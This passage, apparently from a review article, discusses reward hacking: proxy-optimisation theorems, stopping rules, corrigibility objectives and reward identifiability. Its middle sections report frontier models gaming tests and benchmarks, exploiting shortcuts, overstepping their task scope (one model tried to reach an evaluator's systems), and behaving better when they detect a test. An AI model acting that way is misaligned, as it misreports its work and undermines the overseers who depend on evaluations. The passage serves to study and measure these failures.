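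When Karwowski and colleagues applied the rule with the correct angle, it prevented every decline in their experiment, but the average loss of true reward ranged from 10 per cent in the random environments to 44 per cent in the cliff environments. In the random environments, the median loss was only about 0.1 per cent, but some runs lost nearly everything.

The loss arises because the rule protects against every reward within θ of the proxy, although only one of them is the true reward. If the kitchen proxy had been exactly right and the designer had still allowed for an error of 21.8°, the robot would have stopped at a true return of 4.56 instead of 5. Most runs also had no decline to prevent. Even in those that did, according to the trend that Karwowski and colleagues fitted to their data, stopping early helped on average only when the decline exceeded about 21 per cent of the range of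 possible returns.

A designer with a slow but reliable way to judge the true reward can avoid this loss. Whenever the rule would stop the optimiser, the designer refines the proxy, calculates a smaller θ and continues. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this procedure ends at the best policy under the true reward if the refinements can bring θ as close to zero as necessary.

### Can anyone find the turning point in advance?

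Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI cannot predict the effect of strong optimisation. According to the results about tails, that effect depends on how extreme the proxy's errors are compared with the goal's own extremes. Maier and colleagues argue that developers cannot know how these errors are distributed because they cannot write the goal as a formula. They think it is plausible to assume by default that further optimisation does harm, and conclude that developers need to limit it, for example by stopping early enough to leave a safety margin.

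With the stopping rule, a designer can stop safely without knowing where the turning point is. The kitchen robot would stop at the same edge for any angle θ between 10.9° and 90°, so a rough bound would be enough. The designer can also estimate the angle without a formula for the goal. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgements of the true reward or, if the proxy was learned, the amount of training data behind it.

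But an estimate of the angle covers only the cases someone has judged. The household robot's proxy, for example, is correct for four routines and wrong only about hosing down the house, which it scores at 4 a day when the true reward is −100. An expert who judged only the four ordinary routines would estimate an angle of 0°, and the rule would never stop the robot. Including the hosing makes the angle 134°, which is too large for the rule to work at all. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if θ is set too low, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule.

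Maier and colleagues are therefore right about errors that nobody has sampled, but their own remedy has the same weakness, because choosing a safety margin also requires some idea of how wrong the proxy is. No theorem establishes their claim about the default, which is a judgement about general-purpose systems. Decline was the exception in the random environments, but those environments have little in common with a system that handles every kind of task.

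### Counting hacks in language models

The first studies of trained systems used deliberately faulty proxies. Karwowski and colleagues report that most of the hand-built proxies in a study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt led to reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton then optimised language models against reward models that had learned from a "gold standard" reward function. The gold-standard score rose and then fell, but the fall was gentler when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

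For current models, the rates depend heavily on the task. METR found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7 per cent of its runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, and on one of these tasks o3 did it in every run. METR suggests the difference may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, or because the tasks were harder. The true rates may be considerably higher, since each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other caught.

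Instructions can also change how often models hack, but not reliably. On one RE-Bench task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it still planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real consequences. A small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, found hacking in 10 of 10 runs, but only 3 of 10 after a change to the instructions.

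Researchers can remove some of the doubt about what counts as a hack by setting tasks that have no honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters the tests for coding tasks so that they contradict the written specification, so any model that passes must have cheated. Frontier models often did, and stronger models generally cheated more. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the benchmark but had to exclude 54 of 348 tasks of one type and 66 of 348 of another because the alterations had broken the test files. Leaving those tasks in would probably make cheating rates look too low, because even a cheating solution would usually fail them.

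Other studies give models solvable tasks that also have a shortcut. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) does this for agents that use software tools, and *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* used a language model to label hacks among solutions to GSO, a coding benchmark. In cybersecurity, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, counted runs in which a model went outside the scope of its task or broke the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the percentages. Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 cybersecurity runs by 22 models in *Every Model Cheats*.

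| Source | What the percentage is a share of | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| METR | o3's runs on HCAST | 0.7% |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Each model's attempts at tool-use tasks | 0% to 13.9% |
| The Decoder | Each of five models' runs on AISI's cybersecurity tasks | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* | A model's solutions on GSO, on average | 30% |
| Kouremetis | Passes on cybersecurity tasks, with no warning against cheating | 37.1% |
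| *BAITBENCH* | Judges' verdicts on runs with a planted shortcut | 57.1% |

Some of the variation comes from using different denominators. In Kouremetis's study, models passed 41.5 per cent of their attempts but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Cheating was therefore involved in 37.1 per cent of passes but about 15 per cent of all attempts, which is close to the 14.1 per cent (67 of 475 runs) that AISI found for GPT-5.4.

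The rate also depends on auditing. Kouremetis notes that one earlier check of cybersecurity runs found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs, and another found it in 3.4 per cent of successful runs. The rate also varies greatly by task. Within *BAITBENCH*, it was 16.3 per cent for one family of tasks and 82.5 per cent for another.

The effect of warnings varied widely. In *BAITBENCH*, a rule about valid methods lowered the rate by only 6 percentage points. Kouremetis's harshest prompt, which threatened automatic failure, cut the share of runs with cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more when warned.

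Nearly all these studies used tasks where cheating was possible, and often tempting, so their cheating rates don't describe ordinary use. They do show that capable models find loopholes without anyone pointing them out. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in simple grid environments with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. It makes a stronger claim, calling reward hacking "a structural consequence of optimizing proxy objectives with capable models". Its experiments show that the tested models often did well on the visible reward and badly on the hidden objective, but they can't show that every capable model must do so.

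### Does more optimisation produce more gaming?

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of optimisation. It compares four pairs of models with public weights, each pair consisting of a model and a version of it after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The eight settings include a salesperson who can reach a quota only by recording an invalid sale, and a clerk who must summarise a missing article.

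In all four pairs, the model with the extra training gamed its instructions more often, by between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. Much of the training had involved coding, so the models may have learned to game similar tasks. Part of the increase may also reflect greater ability, because the original models sometimes made too little progress on a complicated task to cheat.

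Letting a trained model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models in the study gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Each model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming.

Cheating has not consistently risen or fallen across generations of commercial models. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that hacking declined over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating was frequent enough to make METR's main measure of ability unreliable. That measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. AISI saw no clear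 relationship between capability and cheating among the models it tested, and infers that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a great deal.

Results from the newest models support that inference. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI tested whether models overstep their assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a December 2026 test by the safety firm Gray Swan, which ran each variant of 25 scenarios five times. GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8 per cent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) likewise describes the hacking reported in earlier Claude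 models as resolved in recent versions.

A capable optimiser therefore need not game its objective often, which counts against any claim that gaming is inevitable in practice. But training a model not to cheat changes what the model optimises. The lower rates are evidence that the new training works on the tasks tested, but the scoring programs may still have their loopholes.

### What a low rate can hide

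*EvilGenie* found a decline in cheating but could not rule out that cheating had moved to harder tasks. In *Coding or Cheating?*, which gave eight models three attempts at each of twenty tasks, more models tended to try to cheat on the harder tasks. Newer models have little reason to cheat on a benchmark they can solve honestly, so a falling cheating rate on a fixed benchmark may partly reflect growing skill.

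Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in about 10 per cent of runs on a new benchmark, against about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But in one environment, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent when the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence had hardly any effect on the previous version. peralice calls the results very tentative, but OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra also lists awareness of being evaluated as a limitation of its alignment tests, and reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

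Whether a behaviour counts as a hack can depend on how the task is worded. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) tested Astra's "ability" by asking it to play chess against a strong program. Astra used an available chess engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. When Hoang defined ability as the model's own reasoning, Astra did not use the engine in any of 5 attempts. Its use of the engine in the first test might have been cheating or a reasonable reading of an ambiguous instruction.

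If a model cheats in none of 300 independent runs, its true rate of cheating could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That matters for a system that performs millions of tasks. The rates also don't distinguish trivial shortcuts from dangerous ones. In AISI's most striking case, a model facing an accidentally impossible task ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, but it would count as just one run in a table of rates.

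Extrapolating to more capable optimisers is harder still. Evaluators can count only the hacks they recognise, and a more capable system may find ones they don't. METR therefore regards the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol as partly reassuring, and says that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could increase its concern, because future models might have learned to evade detection. The geometry of the stopping rule suggests that extrapolation could also fail without any concealment. The kitchen robot's true return rises all the way to the edge of the triangle, so measurements taken before that point would show no sign of the decline that follows.

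## How much must be specified before a powerful optimiser is safe?

Measurements on today's systems may not predict what a far more capable optimiser would do, so arguments about such an optimiser have to start from assumptions. The most direct argument is in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026). They prove that, under certain conditions, an optimiser that knows its environment perfectly does worse on average than a policy picked in complete ignorance, unless its proxy carries enough information about the true objective. Their result depends only on how much information the proxy contains, unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which depended on what the proxy left out.

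### Two kinds of ignorance

In this model, an outcome is a whole course of events. For a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software, an outcome would be all the prompts, data and logs still to come. The true reward gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1, and the proxy scores outcomes too. The agent knows the probability of each outcome under each policy, and it follows the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

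The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best expected true reward a policy can earn if whoever picks it knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. The robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little damage.

The *primordial value*, V̄, is the expected true reward when a fully informed agent maximises a reward function unrelated to the designer's wishes. If such functions give different values, V̄ is the highest. A superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an untrained network, for example, would rearrange the world to raise that output, and hardly any of the possible rearrangements would suit people. Marklund and colleagues therefore expect V̄ to be close to 0 and V₀ to be much higher.

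A catastrophe is an expected true reward below a threshold V†. The designer can set the threshold anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 to V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the unrelated function. If the ignorant policy is the reference policy, anything below the threshold is net harm. Whether the harm is severe depends on how low the threshold is and whether a reward near 0 means a ruined world.

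### The lower bound

The theorem measures specification by mutual information, the number of bits the proxy provides about the true reward. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit. If the agent builds the proxy from a k-bit message sent by the designer, such as a program or a set of human choices, the mutual information cannot exceed k. Any minimum for the mutual information is therefore also a minimum for the number of bits the designer must specify.

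The other ingredient is attainability. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over all the environments that might turn out to be the real one. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. According to Theorem 1, an agent whose expected true reward is at least V† must have a proxy with

mutual information ≥ (1/p) × d(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

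where

d(x, y) = x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y))

Here, d is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability x and one that lands heads with probability y. It grows without limit as y approaches 0. In the table, the baseline term is V̄ + σ̄/2.

| Threshold V† | Baseline term | Attainability p | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits (0.3 megabytes) |
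| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 0.2 million bits (26 kilobytes) |
| 0.5 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 14 million bits (1.7 megabytes) |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits (290 gigabytes) |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 | 2.3 bits |

The bound applies to average performance across the designer's possible wishes and the agent's possible environments, so a designer with a much sparser proxy could still get a good result by luck.

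### Why the bound holds

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a toy problem. Suppose each outcome has a 1 per cent chance of being safe and a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and all these chances are independent. Safe outcomes have a true reward of 1, and the rest have a true reward of 0. Although few outcomes are safe, 60 per cent of policies lead to one that is. A policy picked at random therefore earns 0.6 on average, while an agent that maximises an unrelated reward earns 0.01, because the outcome it aims for is no more likely to be safe than any other. Let the threshold be 0.5.

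An environment could divide the outcomes at random into a million groups, then make one random group attainable and rule out the rest. Each outcome would then have the required one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent would see which group it had and bring about the outcome in it with the highest proxy score.

The designer has to write the proxy before anyone knows which pile the agent will face. The proxy therefore fixes a top choice in each of the million piles, and the agent's expected true reward is the share of those choices that are safe. Half of them must be safe to reach the threshold.

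In any one pile, a top choice unrelated to the true reward would be safe 1 per cent of the time. Raising that to 50 per cent takes at least d(0.5, 0.01) = 2.33 bits of information about the rewards in that pile. Those bits don't help with any other pile, because the rewards are independent, so a million piles need 2.33 million bits. Because d is convex, doing well in some piles and badly in others takes at least as much information in total for the same average rate of safe choices.

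The general proof uses the proxy's ranking of all outcomes instead of piles. The agent can attain any given outcome at most a fraction p of the time, so it has to fall back on lower-ranked ones. Roughly the top 1/p outcomes must therefore be good on average.

### Is that a prohibitive amount?

Information about the true reward is easy to store but slow to collect from people. The first row of the table requires a third of a megabyte, which is less text than a typical novel, and the fourth requires 290 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. If a designer learns the reward by asking people which of two randomly drawn outcomes they prefer, each answer adds at most one bit. The first row then requires at least 2.3 million answers, which a large company could collect, and the fourth requires at least 2.3 trillion, or nearly 300 from every person alive.

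Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need a contingency plan listing millions or billions of outcomes because any particular one is probably unattainable. However, d depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. For d to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline term would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. That could be right if outcomes are raw recordings, since nearly all possible recordings are noise. But suppose an optimiser with an arbitrary goal has at least a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving the world in a state with a true reward of 1, and otherwise scores 0. Then d is below 14 bits.

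The attainability factor is just as sensitive to what counts as an outcome. A complete record of the future includes what users will ask, which the agent doesn't control, so no single record is likely to be attainable. Under a coarser description, some outcomes are almost always attainable, such as a household robot staying in its dock and leaving the house as it is. If one outcome is certain to be attainable, p equals 1 and the bound falls to the 2.3 bits in the last row. The theorem then requires no more than 2.3 bits, but this doesn't prove that 2.3 bits would be enough.

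### Similar outcomes

Theorem 1 assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so an agent that learns one outcome is terrible learns nothing about another that differs only by a comma in a log file. No reward model could generalise from its training data under this assumption, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Their Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same true reward, but rewards in different groups are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance that the agent can reach some outcome in the most attainable group.

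Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping outcomes hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. If the environment has no randomness and the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable, a group is no more attainable than any single outcome in it. Without that condition, grouping can help a great deal. Suppose every group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent can then reach at least one outcome in a given group 63 per cent of the time, and the bound drops from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits. Real cases probably lie in between. A house can be clean in many slightly different ways, and few circumstances rule out all of them.

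Neither theorem allows for knowledge that carries over from one group to another, such as the general rule that injuring people is bad. Both also assume that the set of attainable outcomes is unrelated to what the designer wants.

### Updating, restraining or replacing the objective

The factor of a million in the toy problem comes from the designer's ignorance of the environment. A designer who saw the attainable pile before writing the proxy would need at least 2.3 bits instead of 2.3 million. Marklund and colleagues therefore restrict their conclusion to objectives that the designer fixes in advance. They suggest that an agent could do better if it kept learning what the designer wants, through feedback on its behaviour, questions about doubtful outcomes, or the environment itself. They leave open whether such updating can avert catastrophe.

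The bound also assumes that the agent optimises fully. The same paper's Theorem 3, Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that starts from a random choice among the best ignorant policies and incurs a KL penalty for moving away from it. However few bits the designer can send, some proxy within that limit gives an expected true reward above V₀ at some level of optimisation pressure. For finitely many policies and outcomes, this requires only that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

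The proof uses a proxy equal to the true reward multiplied by a small factor, η × r*, plus independent random noise. The expected true reward initially rises at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. If two equally likely policies are worth 0.4 and 0.8, the variance is 0.04. With η = 0.01, the expected true reward starts at 0.6 and initially rises at a rate of 0.0004 per unit of optimisation pressure. The noise doesn't affect this initial rate because it is as likely to favour the worse policy as the better one.

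According to the paper's abstract, the right constraint "yields valuable outcomes", but the theorem guarantees only some gain, which may be tiny. The theorem also covers a proxy built for the purpose, and it gives the designer no rule for when to stop.

Objectives that judge actions instead of outcomes fall outside all three theorems. Marklund and colleagues call them deontological and give the example of training a system to imitate what people do. Using such an objective means giving up much of what makes a powerful optimiser attractive. A designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but can't demonstrate or approve the right steps without some idea of what they are.

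The paper applies its results to any objective that the AI industry's current methods produce. Whether they apply depends on where the action ends and the outcome begins. Passing a set of tests is an outcome, but a reward model for a chatbot scores the reply itself, which is the chatbot's action.

### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

Another argument about how much must be specified comes from *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), which models alignment as a conversation. N agents, some human and some artificial, discuss M objectives, each of which gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents have different beliefs and private information about which state is the real one, and they revise their beliefs as they exchange messages. They reach agreement when, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores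 differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

Nayebi's Proposition 1 states that, for some objectives and beliefs, every way of reaching agreement takes at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. This holds even if the agents cooperate fully and have unlimited computing power. The first version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), proves it with agents who estimate a sum of private numbers. With two agents, the reason for the logarithm is easy to see. Each knows its own number exactly and the other's only roughly, so their estimates of the sum keep differing until they have exchanged both numbers to a precision of about ε. Every further binary digit takes another bit.

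Nayebi's bound grows only in proportion to the number of objectives. Ignoring the constant factor, 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and a tolerance of 0.01 give about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable" and calls this a "No-Free-Lunch" principle. The encoding does become intractable if the number of objectives is astronomical, as in Nayebi's example of a separate objective for every state of the world, but Proposition 1 does not establish that human values require that many.

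When the number of states, D, is large, agents can need a great many bits to agree on even one objective. Proposition 3 covers agents who first settle on a shared set of starting beliefs and who shift their beliefs only gradually with each bit they receive. In the worst case they need on the order of M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν is a lower bound on how far apart their starting beliefs are. D can easily be large, since fifty yes-or-no facts are enough to distinguish about 10¹⁵ states. Nayebi also proves that agents can always reach agreement, using a method whose number of messages grows in proportion to D when everything else stays the same.

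### In what sense is reward hacking inevitable?

Nayebi calls reward hacking "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The main support is Proposition 5, which concerns agents with limited computing power that learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples. If two agents' beliefs differ by only ν, because one thinks a rare state slightly more likely, the sampling method Nayebi studies needs on the order of 1/ν samples in the worst case. Nayebi then sets ν to about e^(−D), where D is the number of states, so the number of samples grows exponentially with D and reaches about 10⁴³ for 100 states.

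The exponential growth comes from the choice of ν. Two agents whose beliefs differ by the same tiny amount would need just as many samples in a world with only a few states. If their beliefs differed by 0.1, this bound would require only about ten samples, even in a vast state space.

Such a small disagreement also hardly affects the expected scores. Every score lies between 0 and 1, so beliefs that differ by ν give expected scores at most ν apart before the agents take their private information into account. An unsampled state becomes important when an optimiser makes it common, as when the household robot learns that proxy D rewards hosing down the house. But Nayebi's model has no optimiser that chooses policies, so the proposition doesn't show that the proxy overrates the unsampled state or that anything will make that state more common.

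Nayebi does establish that evaluators with a limited number of samples will leave some rare states unchecked. Any of the harms on the five-point scale could occur in those states, but the proposition doesn't prove that any of them will. In keeping with this narrower reading, Nayebi advises evaluators to search deliberately for failures in the parts of the state space where safety is at stake, instead of trying to cover everything evenly.

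Nayebi calculates that two limited agents with the same starting beliefs, one objective and a tolerance of one half might need a number of operations with about 19 trillion digits. The example also requires the agents to be hard to tell apart from perfect reasoners. The figure is an upper limit on the time one particular method takes, so it doesn't rule out a much faster method.

### Five objectives in order of priority

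If too many objectives make agreement expensive, a designer could settle for a few. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five that are meant to make an assistant corrigible, which means that it stays open to correction and shutdown. In the basic version, the assistant has one decision to make. It can act at once, shut itself down, or wait for a human to approve the action or switch it off. The five objectives, in falling order of priority, are:

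- wait for the human
- keep the off switch working
- tell the truth
- avoid closing off future options
- do the task.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the five objectives, with weights chosen so that gains on the other four cannot make up for failing to wait. If task rewards lie between −1 and 1, the weights could be 7 for waiting, 5 for leaving the switch working, 4 for truthfulness, 3 for keeping options open and 1 for the task. Acting without waiting lowers the waiting objective from +1 to −1, a loss of 14 points. The assistant could gain at most 13 points in return, with 8 from truthfulness, 3 from keeping options open and 2 from the task. Nayebi's Theorem 1 proves that every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch working and tells the truth.

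Nayebi contrasts this with a proof that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment of a certain kind. The weighted sum is also a single number, but the proof doesn't cover the one-decision game. It assumes that the agent can tamper with its reward and replace all later rewards with more than twice the normal maximum, and the game offers no such action. The assistant behaves well in that game because of what its reward measures. The top objective scores an action (waiting), so Marklund and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it.

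Waiting only helps if the human makes good decisions. Nayebi proves that a corrigible assistant can still do harm on average. To rule that out, Nayebi assumes that the human always switches the assistant off when its plan has a lower expected value than shutdown, and that shutdown itself does no harm on average. If the task reward misleads both the human and the assistant, the human can still approve a bad plan.

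The objectives also have to survive being learned from data. For a single decision, Theorem 2 limits the probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or closes off options to

C × (planning error + 4 × model error)

where C depends on the weights and is about 2.3 in the example. If the assistant's plan is within 0.01 of the best possible and the model error is 0.005, the limit is 7 per cent. However, the model error here is the largest error in the weighted sum over every possible history, and random sampling can easily miss a large error in a rare one. Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to many rounds and to assistants that create other agents, with a limit on the mean-squared error of each learned objective. Nayebi acknowledges that the risk of reward hacking then moves into the coverage of the data and the quality of the evaluation. Five objectives avoid the cost of agreeing on thousands,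 but designers still have to get those five right in situations that their data may never contain.

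## What follows if the true objective cannot be written down or recovered from data?

Calculations of how much a designer must specify assume that some reward function expresses the true objective and that data about people can reveal it, but neither assumption always holds. Some rankings of behaviour match no ordinary reward function, many reward functions can fit the same data equally well, and the reward signal itself may be faulty. Results on each of these problems explain how a proxy comes to differ from the true objective. People cite them as evidence that every objective can be gamed, but some of those differences can't do any harm.

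### Goals that no reward function expresses

According to the reward hypothesis, a common assumption in reinforcement learning, every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some numerical reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines this for Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and action but not on anything earlier. A designer might describe a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of events. For each form, the paper proves that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

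In their simplest interesting example, an agent with two states and two actions must take each action in exactly one state. Suppose a robot cleans the bedroom and the kitchen on alternate days, using either lavender or lemon soap. The owner wants the rooms to smell different but doesn't mind which room gets which soap, so two of the four fixed policies are acceptable.

No reward can make exactly those two policies optimal. A policy's return is the sum of its rewards for the soap choices in the bedroom and the kitchen. Between them, the two acceptable policies use each soap once in each room, and so do the two unacceptable ones (lavender everywhere and lemon everywhere). Both pairs therefore have the same combined return, so if both acceptable policies earn the maximum, both unacceptable ones must too.

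Every reward that distinguishes the four policies therefore misranks some pair, but this need not harm the owner. Suppose the reward is 1 for lavender in the bedroom, 1 for lemon in the kitchen and 0 otherwise. A robot that maximises this reward always makes the rooms smell different. The only error is that the reward ranks the other acceptable policy last.

Other inexpressible goals do lead to a shortfall. Suppose the robot can clean only one room a day, and the owner judges it by whichever room gets less cleaning. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing the room by coin toss each day gives each room an expected visit count of 5. If cleaning the bedroom earns even slightly more reward than cleaning the kitchen, the optimiser cleans the bedroom every day and the kitchen's count is 0. If the two rewards are equal, every policy that always cleans something ties, so the reward doesn't favour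 the coin toss.

Adding memory to the state solves both problems. If the state includes what the robot did yesterday, the designer can reward it for switching soaps or for cleaning the room it neglected. The second reward gives the two rooms counts of 5.26 and 4.74. Abel and colleagues exclude rewards that depend on the whole history, partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast that such rewards are hard to learn.

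Abel and colleagues also show that an efficient algorithm can decide whether a Markov reward exists for a given task in a known, finite environment, and can construct one if it does. The algorithm treats the rewards as unknowns and turns each requirement, such as "this policy must beat that one", into a linear inequality built from visit counts. When they applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, no Markov reward could express some of the sets in nearly every setting, and more sets were inexpressible when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Even if a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

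*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) specifies the requirements that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for when a Markovian reward can express a task in each of three classes: tasks with several objectives, tasks that treat risk as bad in itself, and tasks that depend on what the agent could have done as well as what it did.

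### Rewards that fit the same data

Even if a suitable reward exists, the designer may not know it. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer it from an expert's behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, these always include the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. A learner can usually exclude this reward by assuming that the expert takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so any action the expert never takes must be worse.

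Many other candidate rewards remain. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), a separate paper from the one on hackable pairs, works out which rewards a learner cannot tell apart even with unlimited data. In that paper, rewards may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, s′.

One such ambiguity is potential shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward to

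R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole course of events, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the ranking, because it multiplies every return by that number. A shaped or rescaled copy of the true reward therefore ranks policies the same way as the original, so an optimiser cannot game one relative to the other.

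For example, suppose a robot's dock has a potential of 2 and the hallway a potential of 5, with γ = 0.9 and no other rewards. Moving from the dock to the hallway gives a reward of 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, and moving back gives −3.2. A robot that shuttles between them forever collects a discounted total of −2, the same as if it stayed in the dock. If the designer had instead given a reward of 2.5 for each entry to the hallway and no penalty for leaving, shuttling would have earned about 13. Shaping therefore lets a designer reward progress without creating the trap that Marklund and colleagues found when a proxy rewards a stepping stone for its own sake.

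Shaping stays harmless when the environment changes, provided the discount factor doesn't, because the shaping terms cancel along every trajectory. The ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution can be harmful when the environment changes. An action's expected reward is an average over the states it may lead to, and very different rewards can have the same average.

Suppose a robot can clean the stairs with a dry cloth, for a reward of 0, or with a wet mop. In the training house, it falls 1 per cent of the time when it mops. The true reward for mopping is 1 if the robot stays upright and −99 if it falls, which averages 0. A learned reward of −1 for staying upright and 99 for falling also averages 0, so an expert's choices between cloth and mop would be the same under both. In a house with slippery stairs, where the robot falls half the time when it mops, mopping is worth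 an average of −49 under the true reward and 49 under the learned one.

Theorem 4.2 in the paper generalises this. Wherever the new environment's dynamics differ from the old one's, one can choose any expected values and find a reward that produces them and still fits the old data perfectly. The result covers every data source a learner could compute from the long-run values of actions, including demonstrations by experts who are optimal or make random mistakes. It doesn't cover people's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, since someone who sees the robot fall can say this is worse than staying upright. The theorem also doesn't predict that a learner will choose the reward that favours falling. The choice depends on the learner's own biases, and the data don't guarantee either outcome.

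In an unchanged environment, most of the ambiguity is harmless:

| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined | Can it mislead a perfect optimiser in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour, including all equally good actions | Everything except which actions are optimal | No |
| Behaviour in which costlier mistakes are rarer, in a known pattern | Shaping and redistribution | No |
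| Comparisons of stretches of behaviour, with errors in a known pattern | Rewards for moves that cannot happen | No |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of behaviour | In some environments, how strong the preferences are | Yes, if outcomes are uncertain |

If people confuse two options more often when the options are closer in value, comparisons with errors carry more information than comparisons without them, because the frequency of errors shows how far apart the options are. Error-free answers show that people prefer a spotless house to an ordinary one and an ordinary one to a flooded one, but not whether they would accept a 1 per cent risk of a flood to have a spotless house instead of an ordinary one.

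The first row also needs a caution. A learned reward that matches the true one only in its optimal actions may misrank all the other policies, and real optimisers often settle on one of those. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that preserving the whole ranking may be prudent.

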